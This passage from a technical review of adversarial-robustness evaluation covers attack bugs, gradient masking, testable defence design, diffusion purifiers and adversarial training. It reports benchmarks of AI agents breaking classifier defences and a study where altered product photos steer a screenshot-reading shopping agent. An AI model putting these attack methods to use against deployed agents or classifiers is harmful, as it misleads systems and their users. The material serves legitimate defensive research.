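Fort tried to reproduce the attack with a separate program that tracked the size of the changes, got different results, and found the error in the attackers' code. The lead author confirmed the error on 10 December 2024, and Tramèr, the senior author, acknowledged it publicly two days later. With the error fixed, the attack still reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 11.3%. The conclusion that AutoAttack had greatly overstated the defence's robustness was therefore right, although the original evidence for it was invalid.

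Fort maintains that the defence has meaningful robustness. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-100, a larger model using 54 layers of the network kept more than 20% accuracy under adaptive attacks within the budget. The measured accuracy is only an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy. A figure close to 20% would also support part of the case against the defence, because AutoAttack had left a similar model with 48% accuracy.

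Fort's other objection is that some successful attacks may have changed what the picture shows. At a lecture in November 2024, Fort showed the audience two attacked images with a short list of possible categories. Most people agreed with the model, calling an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain. If an altered image looks like a road to people, the original label no longer applies and the image is not an adversarial example. Two selected images and a short list of answers are weak evidence that this happens often. A proper test would need many images, unaltered images for comparison, and viewers who could name any category.

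Bugs can also weaken an attack, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, summarise tests of 102 attack implementations on nine networks. Every attack had the same limit on forward and backward passes. For each network, they plotted the lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each perturbation budget. An attack's optimality score measures how close its own curve comes to this combined curve, and a score of 100% means the two are the same.

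*AttackBench* (2024) scored each attack by comparing it only with the other attacks in the study. On CIFAR-10, one library's version of APGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD in AutoAttack, scored 90.9%, while the version in ART, another widely used library, scored 26%. Cinà and colleagues say that such gaps often come from details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss. An evaluator who picked the weaker version could report a much higher robust accuracy for the same model, believing the attack was the same. The study also found five programming errors in the attacks' code. Because the scores are relative, even an attack with a perfect score may miss examples that all the others miss.

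Reproducing a known result is an easy way to catch errors of both kinds. Sabre's paper reported that ordinary adversarial training kept 30% accuracy on handwritten digits with an attack budget of 0.3 on a 0–1 scale. According to Carlini, the correct figure is over 90%. The error made Sabre look like a much larger improvement than it was, and the designers could have caught it by comparing their figure with published results before testing anything new.

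### Checking the examples with a separate program

After the error came to light, Zhang and colleagues began checking their saved images with a separate script. A complete check has these steps:

1. Load the original images from the dataset, not from the attack's own files.
2. Confirm that no pixel has changed by more than the budget or left the valid brightness range.
3. Load the designers' own code and weights, without any change made for the attack.
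4. Classify each saved image, several times if the defence is random, and compare the answers with the correct labels.

The second step would have caught the accumulating changes at once.

The third step matters because strong attacks often alter the defence. To break Sabre's third release, Carlini switched off the rounding during the attack and restored it for the final measurement. If he had counted successes with the rounding still off, he would have measured a different model. Saving an image can also affect the result, because a file that stores brightness as whole numbers may round away part of a small change. Only images that still fool the defence after being saved and reloaded should count.

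Saved images also let the designers check a result without running the attack. Before publishing their results, Tramèr and colleagues offered code or adversarial examples to the designers of all thirteen defences. Every group accepted that the attacks worked except one, which did not reply.

The separate check prevents an evaluator from claiming too many successes. It cannot detect an attack that is too weak, because a weak attack produces fewer valid images. To identify one, an evaluator still needs the active test, the indicators of attack failure, or a comparison with a known result.

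### How well AI agents can do this work

Breaking a defence is a good test for AI agents because anyone can check whether the altered images fool the classifier. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents a defence's code, a working version of its classifier, a budget and 1,000 images, and asked them to alter the images. A defence counted as broken if the classifier's accuracy on the altered images was less than half its accuracy on the unaltered ones.

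The benchmark contains 75 defence implementations, of which 51 are research code from 46 papers. Carlini, Rando and colleagues started with more than 600,000 papers and narrowed them down to 211 varied defences with public code, but they could not get most of these to run within a few hours. The other 24 implementations are published defences rewritten for a Google self-study course to make them easy to analyse.

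In this first version of the study, an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course exercises. It broke 9 of the 51 research implementations by one count in the paper and 6 by another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke fewer exercises (13) but more research implementations (11). The table shows how many of the 51 research implementations each model got through at each of the agents' four stages.

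| Stage | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Run the classifier on an image | 15 | 31 |
| Obtain a gradient | 12 | 22 |
| Carry out a single-step attack | 8 | 13 |
| Carry out PGD | 6 | 11 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 20 of the 51 defences before any attack began, which means that many of its failures were ordinary software problems. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, mainly because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

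Other failures involved gradient masking directly. In one case, the agent gave a non-differentiable step a made-up gradient that returned the sum of the pixels. When PGD ran but the gradients did not help the attack, the agent never correctly identified a fix. It could run a standard attack but could not make the diagnosis that an obscured model requires.

The published version of the benchmark (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) includes a newer model, Claude Opus 4, which broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the research code. Pooling the strongest agents raised these figures to 87% and 37%. The gap between the two remained large, so success on simplified defences is a poor guide to how useful an agent is to an evaluator.

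The benchmark's definition of a break does not measure obscurity. A model with 90% accuracy on unaltered images and a correctly reported robust accuracy of 40% counts as broken as soon as an agent reproduces the known result. A model whose designers claim 80% robust accuracy does not count as broken if an agent lowers its accuracy to 50%, although this proves at least 30 points of obscurity. A better score for exposing obscured models would compare the agent's result with the lowest accuracy the designers reported.

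All these figures come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and they almost certainly understate what agents can do at the end of 2026. Many of the failures came from difficulty with unfamiliar code, which agents now handle much better. Agents can also improve on published attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), agents with a library of existing attacks on language models devised new white-box algorithms that outperformed more than 30 earlier methods. Reviews have been slow to include newer results, and Talluri still cites the first version's success rates of 75% on exercises and 13% on research code.

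## How should a defence be built so that its weaknesses can be found?

Many of the failed evaluations described so far were predictable from the design of the defence. Uesato and colleagues suggest that designers first ask whether the planned evaluation would detect adversarial inputs if the model had them. This is easier to answer than whether the model will be robust. Robustness depends on what the network learns, but a step that could hinder the evaluation, such as rounding, is visible in the design.

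### Predicting obscurity from the design

Uesato and colleagues offer two heuristics, one of which is to ask whether an attack with unlimited computing power would find the inputs on which the actual defence fails. A transfer attack is not guaranteed to find them, because its objective is to fool a different model, the stand-in. This is true even if the stand-in shares weights with the target, although training it to imitate the target can help. PGD on the complete defence has the right objective, because it computes its loss from the same function that will classify the image.

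The other heuristic is whether gradient methods can optimise the true objective. Gradient attacks work for largely the same reasons as gradient-based training, since both need gradients that predict the effect of the next step. Features that make a network hard to train, such as vanishing gradients and discrete operations, therefore also make it hard to attack with gradients.

A test can satisfy one heuristic without satisfying the other. PGD on a classifier with JPEG compression has the right objective but no usable gradient. A transfer attack that leaves out the compression has a useful gradient, but it comes from a different model than the one being tested.

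Uesato and colleagues checked the heuristics on five defences. They expected four to be obscured (JPEG compression, PixelDefend, the denoiser and random resizing), and stronger attacks reduced all four to 10% accuracy or less. They did not expect the fifth, an adversarially trained network, to be obscured. It kept 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under the gradient-free attack SPSA, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images.

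All five predictions held, but these were clear cases. Uesato and colleagues call their framework a rough sieve, and it would also miss masking that arises in training. For example, the design of the TRADES networks described earlier doesn't show which random seeds will produce masked gradients.

### Rules for a testable defence

The heuristics and failures in earlier sections suggest seven practical rules. The last column shows whether each rule is one that researchers have argued for or an inference from their results.

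| Rule | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Make every step differentiable | An attack can follow the gradient through the whole defence | Literature |
| Avoid randomness, or supply a deterministic version | Evaluators need fewer repeated runs and can use more kinds of test | Literature |
| Avoid long inner loops | Gradients through many steps can vanish or explode | Literature |
| Keep each run cheap | Evaluators can afford more attack steps and more images | Inference |
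| Expose the logits and keep them moderate | Saturated probabilities can reduce the gradient to zero | Inference |
| Make each component removable | Evaluators can find the part that blocks an attack and build a close stand-in | Inference |
| Publish the weights and the attack code | Others can test the same model and look for bugs in the attack | Literature for weights, inference for attack code |

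Uesato and colleagues argue for differentiable steps and against long loops. Lucas and colleagues advise designers to avoid randomness where possible and, when they can't, to also evaluate a deterministic version. The 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues ask designers to release their models and source code. The argument for publishing attack code comes from the first attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere", which contained an error that one of the defence's designers found only by examining the attackers' program.

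Removing a non-differentiable step from a defence does not necessarily make it less robust. Replacing softmax with a rule that outputs 1 for the top category and 0 for the rest makes any classifier non-differentiable, but every adversarial example still works, so the change adds no robustness.

A smooth component may also do the same job as a non-smooth one. The PixelDefend paper reported that gradient descent made images less probable instead of more, so the defence used a slow search that adjusted one pixel at a time. Uesato and colleagues replaced the model's 256 separate brightness levels with a continuous distribution, and gradient descent then worked.

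An ordinary undefended classifier can follow all seven rules, so following them is not evidence of robustness.

### Redesigning a pipeline

Suppose a website screens uploaded images in four stages. It compresses each image with JPEG, resizes it by a random amount, classifies it, and rejects it if a detector's suspicion score is high. The designers ran PGD on the classifier alone, and the full pipeline handled 70% of the altered images correctly. This test fails the first heuristic because the attack's objective leaves out three of the four stages.

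| Stage | How it hinders an attack | Change to the design | What to supply if the stage stays as it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Rounding makes the gradient zero | Remove it | A smooth version for the backward pass |
| Random resizing | Each gradient fits only one size and position | Use one fixed size | Control of the random seed, and a way to run many sizes at once |
| Classifier | Extreme logits can make the gradient vanish | Train it to give less extreme logits | The logits before softmax |
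| Detector | A yes-or-no answer has no slope, and an attack may ignore it | Return the suspicion score | The score, its gradient and the threshold |

The designers have little reason to keep the compression or the random resizing as protection, since adaptive attacks reduced both to about 0% accuracy in the tests described earlier. If they keep the detector, the attack needs an objective that covers both of the remaining stages. Let J be the margin of the correct category, d the suspicion score and τ the score at which the detector starts to reject images. One suitable objective is

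M(x) = max( J(x), d(x) − τ ),

which the attacker tries to make as small as possible. M is negative exactly when the classifier is wrong and the detector accepts the image.

Suppose one altered image has J = −3 and a suspicion score 2 above the threshold, while another has J = −0.5 and a score 0.2 below it. An attack that uses only J selects the first image, which the detector rejects. M is 2 for the first image and −0.2 for the second, so an attack that uses M selects the second, which the detector accepts. If J and d have very different scales, the evaluator can multiply either one by a positive number without changing whether M is negative.

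The evaluator then runs PGD on M and tests the saved images on the pipeline that the website uses. If the classifier has no robustness of its own, accuracy will probably fall from 70% to near zero. The designers should treat that fall as evidence of a weakness that their first test missed, not as damage caused by the redesign.

### Diffusion purification

The best measured case of a design that breaks several of these rules is diffusion purification. A diffusion model is a generative network that learns to remove random noise from images. The purifier first adds noise to the incoming image,

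noisy image = √α × x + √(1 − α) × noise,

where α is between 0 and 1 and a smaller α means more noise. The noise is meant to drown out the attacker's changes. The diffusion model then removes it step by step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the best-known version. It is random, slow and built around a long loop.

Even a correct gradient is hard to compute because the loop is long, and a normal backward pass needs the intermediate results of every denoising step, which take up too much memory. Many evaluators therefore used BPDA, which skips the purifier in the backward pass. DiffPure's designers used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient with a numerical solver. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) questioned this choice because the result depends on how well the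 solver performs. *DiffAttack* (2023) processed the loop in segments to save memory. *ADBM* (2024) still judged the adaptive tests of DiffPure insufficient, and used checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the rest.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, then found faults in the checkpointing code as well. They identified five problems in earlier evaluations:

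- Attacks averaged too few random draws, so their gradients were very noisy. Running the draws in parallel allowed up to 128 per gradient on CIFAR-10.
- Rounding could make the backward pass run the denoising network at slightly different time settings from the forward pass.
- The backward pass did not always reuse the same random noise, which can bias the gradient of some purifiers.
- Some purifiers repeatedly compare the image they are cleaning with the original input, and the code left this comparison out of the gradient.
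- The code for one recent attack, DiffHammer, used a faulty version of a published approximation.

Leaving the comparison out of the gradient is especially serious for recent purifiers that start from pure noise. They use the input only for the comparison, so the gradient then contains no information about how to change the input.

Kassis and colleagues also objected that most researchers counted successes by purifying the final altered image once and recording whether the classifier was right. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, pointed out that this understates the risk from an attacker who resubmits an image. Their stricter measure typically used ten purifications and counted the defence as beaten if any led to an error. With ten purifications, an altered image that fools the classifier in 15% of purifications beats the defence about 80% of the time.

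With corrected gradients and repeated purification, Kassis and colleagues measured robustness below 17.19%. Lucas and colleagues had measured 88% for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 the year before. The definition of success also changed, so the difference overstates how much the old gradients had hidden. But Kassis and colleagues also report that, under the single-purification measure, AutoAttack with corrected gradients was significantly stronger than earlier attacks, so the faulty gradients had hidden some weaknesses.

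Kassis and colleagues argue that purification has these weaknesses because the denoiser is itself a neural network, and an attack that uses the correct gradient will manipulate its output. This disputes the usual account, in which the diffusion model moves every image back towards natural images and an attacker can only try to evade it. They describe the attack as optimising the denoiser's parameters, but the attacker controls only the input to the denoising steps, and through it their output. The denoiser's stored weights never change.

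Taking a majority vote over many purified copies of an input restored some robustness to attacks with a fixed budget. Kassis and colleagues then used smooth changes spread over many neighbouring pixels, and robustness fell to about 0% even with the vote. This attack is a warning about purification in general, but *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) describes the attack's changes as perceptually guided, which is a different limit from a cap on each pixel, so the result is weaker evidence about robustness under the usual budget.

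Newer purifiers, including Wesego and Rooshenas's own, optimise the image directly while cleaning it, which adds another way to get the gradient wrong. Suppose one update moves a pixel x halfway towards a target T(x) that the denoiser calculates from the image, so the new value is 0.5x + 0.5T(x). If T falls by 2 for every unit that x rises, the new value changes at a rate of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Software that treats the target as a constant gives +0.5, and an attack that relies on it moves the pixel the wrong way.

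TARO treats its target as constant to save computation. Wesego and Rooshenas ran separate tests to check that this did not account for its improved results. They found that differentiating an inner loop incorrectly can severely inflate robustness figures, and they recommend attacking the complete purifier, including its loop.

Some of the denoising loop may be unnecessary. *ADBM* tests two denoising procedures on CIFAR-10. With the first, cutting 100 denoising steps to one left robust accuracy almost unchanged (41.2% and 41.4%) and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 93.5% to 91.8%. With the second, a single step gave 17.6% accuracy on unaltered images. Where a designer can use the first procedure, a single step gives a purifier that is about as robust by this measure and far easier to attack properly.

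### Compression as a cheaper purifier

Learned compression networks clean an image in one pass, which makes them fast enough to test thoroughly. Räber and colleagues timed a diffusion purifier by Lee and Kim at over 60 minutes for 100 images on one graphics card. CRDR, the compression network described earlier, took 1.5 seconds, and the classifier took another 0.5 seconds.

A 400-step attack on 100 images would therefore need at least 400 hours, or nearly 17 days, just to run the diffusion purifier forwards. The same number of forward runs through CRDR and the classifier would take about 13 minutes.

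The longer attack makes a large difference. The table shows the percentage accuracy of an ImageNet classifier with CRDR at its more realistic setting, under white-box PGD on 5,000 images. Budgets are on the 0–255 scale.

| PGD steps | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.1 | 24.4 | 13.9 |
| 50 | 23.3 | 10.9 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 20.8 | 8.9 | 2.5 |
| 400 | 19.2 | 6.5 | 1.3 |

Räber and colleagues also compared CRDR with diffusion purifiers under ten steps of PGD at a budget of 4. CRDR kept 35.9% accuracy, DiffPure 38.7% and Lee and Kim's purifier 42.2%. This is weak evidence that the diffusion purifiers are more robust, because CRDR lost almost half its accuracy when the attack ran longer, and nobody had tested the diffusion purifiers against the longer attack. In a small trial at a budget of 8, Räber and colleagues reduced the accuracy of Lee and Kim's purifier to about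 20%.

A differentiable design can still mask its gradients. Software can compute the gradients of Hyperprior, another compression network, without special treatment. With a perturbation budget of 4, accuracy was 78.8% under white-box PGD and 48.8% under an attack that ignored the compression. It fell to 1.0% under an attack that used the gradients of a trained imitation of Hyperprior.

Compressing an image several times in a row had also looked promising as a defence. Räber and colleagues found that its robustness came largely from gradient masking, and that attacking through fewer repetitions lowered accuracy significantly. They also added CRDR to 11 of the top models on RobustBench, and all 11 became less accurate. An evaluator who can switch a component off can quickly run the same kind of comparison to see whether it is worth keeping.

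### Purifiers for AI agents

Some AI agents read screenshots of web pages and decide what to click, so anyone who supplies a picture on the page can try to influence the choice. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested purifiers on an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an image-and-text model. The agent had to pick a requested product from five on a simulated shopping page. The attacker could change the photo of one wrong product by up to 64 on the 0–255 scale, which is visible but leaves the product recognisable.

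The table shows the percentage of correct choices on 60 pages. One set of attacks targeted the undefended agent, and the other included attacks optimised through the purifier.

| Defence | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker aware of the defence |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Added noise | 39.6 | 12.1 |
| Diffusion purifier, four steps | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| Same purifier with more noise | 89.2 | 80.8 |

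The diffusion purifiers did much better than the simple defences, but their true accuracy could be far lower. The attack averaged over only two random draws per step, compared with the 128 that Kassis and colleagues could use on CIFAR-10, so Lin and colleagues call the results upper bounds. They recommend that designers of future purifiers also check that a longer attack gives the same result and that accuracy does not rise with the budget.

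Their results support two of the inferred rules. The four-step purifier was about as robust as the original 200-step version against attackers unaware of it, and took 1.05 seconds per run instead of 45.57. The original design applied extra noise to regions it estimated to be important. Removing this feature changed accuracy under attack by 3.3 points, which was within the margin of error, and a larger test found a difference of 1.6 points. An evaluator can safely remove a component that complicates the attack and adds no measurable protection.

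A defence should also preserve accuracy on unaltered images. Shrinking each image to the diffusion model's usual size made the purifier faster, but in a separate test on questions about text in photographs, it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 35.7 points. Processing the full-size image in overlapping tiles lowered accuracy by only 4.0 points.

### The case for secrecy

A design that helps evaluators may also help attackers. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) studied attackers who cannot see or query the target model and so have to rely on transfer attacks, which are developed on a stand-in model. They ran nine attacks on 181 models, some of which had a defence such as adversarial training.

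Attackers did better when their stand-in model matched the target in whether it had a defence. Against undefended CIFAR-10 models, undefended stand-ins lowered accuracy by 49.2 percentage points more than the best defended stand-in did. Against defended models, even the worst defended stand-in lowered accuracy by 4.6 points more than undefended ones did. On ImageNet, the corresponding gaps were 25.1 and 1.7 points. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that merely revealing whether a model has a defence can sometimes make it less secure.

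These averages suggest that a company that would use a defence anyway gains little from secrecy. The accuracies below are invented, but the gaps between the columns are close to those in the CIFAR-10 results.

| Target model | Attacker's stand-in is undefended | Attacker's stand-in is defended |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 34% | 83% |
| Defended | 83% | 78% |

If the company announces that its model is defended, attackers use a defended stand-in and accuracy is 78%. If it keeps the choice secret and uses the undefended model about 9% of the time, accuracy is about 78.5% whichever stand-in the attacker picks. Secrecy therefore adds only half a percentage point of accuracy against an attacker who reasons well, though it adds 5 points against one who wrongly assumes that the model has no defence. The gains could be larger for other models and attacks.

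Some designers deliberately mislead attackers. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, leave the classifier unchanged but alter the probabilities it returns. They aim to make the slope an attacker infers from these probabilities point away from the true one, without changing the top category. Suppose a change to an image lowers the classifier's original probability for "cat" from 60% to 55%. The attacker might instead see a rise from 56% to 58% and discard a useful change.

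On CIFAR-10, this reduced the success rate of the Square attack from 99.38% to 30.71% within 1,000 queries. The protection is probably less durable than that figure suggests. During attacks on ten images, the inferred slope differed from the true one by 25° to 28° on average. With a difference of 27°, the attacker would misjudge about 15% (27/180) of small random changes, so most of its decisions would still be right. The limit of 1,000 queries is also low, since black-box attacks often need more than 100,000.

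The adaptive tests were weak too. One attack averaged the answers to a repeated query, which can't help against a defence that always gives the same answer. On another classifier, the better of the two adaptive attacks succeeded on 30.12% of images, compared with 33.83% for the ordinary Square attack. Javeri and colleagues didn't test attacks that use only the top category, which their defence leaves unchanged.

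Honest users who rely on the model's stated confidence also get a distorted figure. On ImageNet, the returned probabilities differed from the real ones by a total of 0.58 on average.

A company can withhold the weights, the choice of defence and the true probabilities from the public while giving evaluators full access. Javeri and colleagues' method suits this arrangement because it never changes the top category. An evaluator can remove it and attack the classifier directly, and every adversarial example found this way will also fool the public version. Full access helps less with JPEG rounding or a long purification loop, because these obstruct the evaluator's own gradients. A designer who wants to slow attackers down should therefore do so in a layer that evaluators can switch off, and report robust accuracy without it.

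Under this arrangement, fewer people can look for mistakes. Carlini found the flaws in Sabre as an outsider working from released code, and a company's chosen evaluators might have missed them. A secret can also leak, which is another reason to measure robustness as if the attacker already knew it.

### Whom randomness hinders

Randomness is harder to justify as a way of slowing attackers, because it seems to hinder evaluators more. An attacker can resubmit an altered image and needs to see only the model's final answers. Wang and colleagues assumed that a service would block the attacker after about ten attempts, as a login system might. Kassis and colleagues reply that spam and phishing filters often keep no record of earlier attempts, so attackers can retry as often as they like.

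Randomness in a defence hinders evaluators because it obstructs both gradient and gradient-free attacks. Lucas and colleagues add that it prevents a quick check of whether the loss is smooth.

The experiment with a fixed version of DiffPure suggests that randomness added little real protection. Fixing the noise lowered robust accuracy from 88% to 67%, but alternating between two noise patterns gave 83%, and rotating among three gave 88%, the same as fresh noise. An attacker who knew the three patterns could average over them with little extra computation, so the 21-point gain probably reflects a weakness in the attack.

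A deterministic version also makes a grid search possible. Lucas and colleagues pick one to six directions in which to change an image and try a regular grid of combinations within a small distance of the original. With six directions and nine positions along each, the grid has 9⁶, or 531,441, points. They then run random search and PGD in the same directions. If the grid contains adversarial examples that PGD misses, the gradients are probably misleading.

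They tried this on an undefended network and on one with k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the largest outputs in each layer. The table shows the percentage of known vulnerable images that each method found.

| Network | Grid | Random search | PGD, one run | PGD, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98 | 99 | 92 | 100 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 95 | 88 | 63 | 91 |

PGD with 20 runs found every vulnerable image on the undefended network but missed 9% of the vulnerable images on the defended one. The test is simple and requires no knowledge of how the defence works, but it covers only a tiny part of the region an attacker can search.

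In randomised smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies described earlier, the certificate depends on the statistics of fresh noise and does not hold if the noise pattern is fixed. A designer who wants the certificate has to keep the random version in use and give evaluators a fixed version for attack tests.

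## Can training make a model easier to test or to verify?

A network designed without rounding, randomness or long loops can still lack useful gradients, because it can learn to mask them during training. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* describes classifiers with a fully differentiable front end that resisted the gradient attacks in AutoAttack, including FAB, which its designers had presented as resilient to gradient masking.

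Some training methods accidentally reward masking. Others make the loss easier for an attack to follow or the network easier for a verifier to analyse.

### What adversarial training rewards

Adversarial training searches for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average over images of [ max over δ of ℓ(x + δ) ],

where δ is a change within the budget and ℓ is the loss. An exact solution to the inner problem would give the adversarial risk. In practice an attack has to stand in for it, so training minimises the surrogate risk for that attack. By the definition of obscurity,

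surrogate risk = adversarial risk − obscurity.

The training loss can therefore fall because the network has fewer adversarial examples or because the attack finds fewer of them. Suppose the adversarial risk is 60% and the obscurity is 5 points, so the surrogate risk is 55%. One weight update could lower the adversarial risk to 50%, while another could leave it at 60% and raise the obscurity to 15 points. Both bring the surrogate risk to 45%, so the training loss doesn't show which one happened. Adversarial training needs an attack that stays effective as the network adapts to it.

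### Checking a PGD-trained network

Uesato and colleagues used SPSA, the gradient-free attack, to check whether the adversarially trained network described earlier had learned to mask its gradients. At a budget of 8 (on the 0–255 scale), the network kept 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA. SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of CIFAR-10 images.

SPSA suits this test because it measures the effect of finite changes, so it can step over small ripples in the loss that would distort the gradient. Uesato and colleagues also compared the final margins image by image and found that the two attacks reached similar values on almost all images.

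They called the result "far from conclusive". It shows that the network's obscurity to PGD is at least 0.2 points, but it sets no upper limit. It does support the narrower claim that the network had not learned the kind of ripples that SPSA can cross.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, note that a later attack, AutoAttack, lowers the accuracy of many such models by 2 to 3 points below the original PGD figures. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a different attack, BETA, matches AutoAttack on adversarially trained models, which is mild evidence that neither attack misses many adversarial examples.

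A transfer attack from a second adversarially trained network would be another useful check. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that adversarial examples can transfer well between robust networks of different designs, but poorly between a robust and an ordinary network of the same design.

Adversarially trained models are now far more accurate under attack than in 2018, when the figure was 47%. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained a transformer that classifies 95.76% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and 74.97% after AutoAttack at a budget of 8. Extra training data raised a smaller transformer's accuracy under 40 steps of PGD from 56.85% to 73.77%, with 90% of the training images generated by a diffusion model.

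The top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, with a score of 75.28%, is a version of MeanSparse. An attack using BPDA lowered that design's score on another leaderboard. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks a network by Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10.

Making these models robust still lowers their accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel calculates that the MeanSparse model trails the best undefended CIFAR-10 classifier by 5.9 points. Across the 96 models that could be matched to an undefended network of the same or a similar design, the average gap was 7.6 points.

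### Single-step training and sudden collapse

Training on a ten-step attack adds ten forward and backward passes to every weight update. Training on the single-step attack of Goodfellow and co-authors adds only one, which makes it attractive for large networks. But single-step training can fail abruptly, a problem Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw this failure around the 23rd pass through the training images when they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8. They also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget.

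| Measured on test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under the single-step attack | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Lower bound on obscurity to the single-step attack | 3.4 points | 86.7 points |

The network had lost all its robustness to PGD, and the gradient at an image was now only weakly related to the gradient at nearby points. A developer tracking only the single-step attack would think that robust accuracy had doubled.

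The cause was easier to see in a very small network with one layer of four filters, each of which responds to a small pattern of pixels. After the collapse, one filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion couldn't trace the failure to particular filters in deep networks.

Wong and colleagues recommended starting the single step from a random point. This raised the largest budget that worked from 6 to 9, but at 10, accuracy under PGD was again 0%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that the random start helps mainly by shortening the average change. They took a step of 7 instead of 8 without a random start, stopped training before any collapse, and got 45.35% accuracy, compared with 45.60% for the random start.

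The weakness has persisted in later methods. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that training with N-FGSM, a newer single-step method, gave 0% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 at the largest budget tested. Ten-step PGD training gave 4.13%, so there was little robustness to lose at that budget.

A drop in robust accuracy late in training is not always a sign of masking. Networks trained on PGD examples often gradually become less robust on test images while staying robust on the training images. Catastrophic overfitting, by contrast, destroys robustness on both sets.

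### Logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tried to improve adversarial training by rewarding a network for giving similar logits to an image and its attacked version. Their loss is

ℓ(x) + λ × D(logits at x, logits at x + δ),

where D is a distance and λ sets its weight. They reported that this raised ImageNet accuracy under white-box PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%. The attacker had a budget of 16 and had to make the model choose a particular wrong category.

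In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the released model and reduced its accuracy to 0.6%. They first raised the number of steps in the designers' own attack code from 20 to 100, which was enough to lower accuracy significantly. Their plots showed that the loss around some images was bumpier than in an ordinary network, so PGD needed more steps but still succeeded. Kannan's group accepted the result and replied that the published figures came from other, unreleased models.

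Two variants need less computation and don't use adversarial examples in training. Clean logit pairing trains the model to produce similar logits for pairs of unaltered images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained all three kinds of model on handwritten digits. The table gives accuracy in per cent at a budget of 76.5 (0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1).

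| Training | PGD, default settings | SPSA | PGD, more and larger steps | The same from 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 44.8 | 29.1 | 4.1 |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 54.1 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0 | 94.4 | 93.8 | 88.9 |
| Adversarial training | 95.2 | 92.9 | 92.7 | 88.0 |

The two low-compute methods had mostly just masked the networks' gradients. Adversarial logit pairing did about as well as adversarial training on the digits, though Mosbach and colleagues were unsure whether its small advantage was real. Logit squeezing also shows why moderate logits shouldn't be a goal in themselves, since they prevent saturation but the loss can still be too jagged for an attack to follow.

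The last column shows how much restarts help. If PGD succeeds from only one starting point in 1,000, ten starts find an adversarial example about 1% of the time, and 10,000 starts almost always find one.

These results show that the check by Uesato and colleagues could detect this kind of masking but probably could not measure it. In the two masked networks, SPSA missed roughly half of the images that the strongest attack broke, so a low success rate for SPSA is weak evidence of robustness. But SPSA beat default PGD by 16 to 18 points on both networks, so comparing the two attacks would have revealed a problem. On the network that Uesato and colleagues trained, by contrast, SPSA did worse than PGD.

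### Training for a smoother loss

The simplest remedy is a stronger training attack. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) varied the number of PGD steps used in training. Networks trained with one or two steps had 0% accuracy under a strong attack at a budget of 8, while those trained with four, eight or sixteen had about 46%. The number of steps needed depends on other details of training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reached 48.4% with two steps, which they attributed to a better step size and learning-rate schedule.

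GradAlign, their own remedy, keeps the single-step attack and adds a penalty to the training loss:

average of [ 1 − cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η)) ],

where η is a random change within the budget. If the gradient is (2, −2) at the image and (2, −1) at the random point, the cosine similarity is 0.95 and the penalty is 0.05. If the second gradient is (2, 2), the similarity is 0 and the penalty is 1. Computing the penalty needs no search, though it makes single-step training about three times slower.

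The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs without early stopping. The PGD attack used 50 steps and 10 starts.

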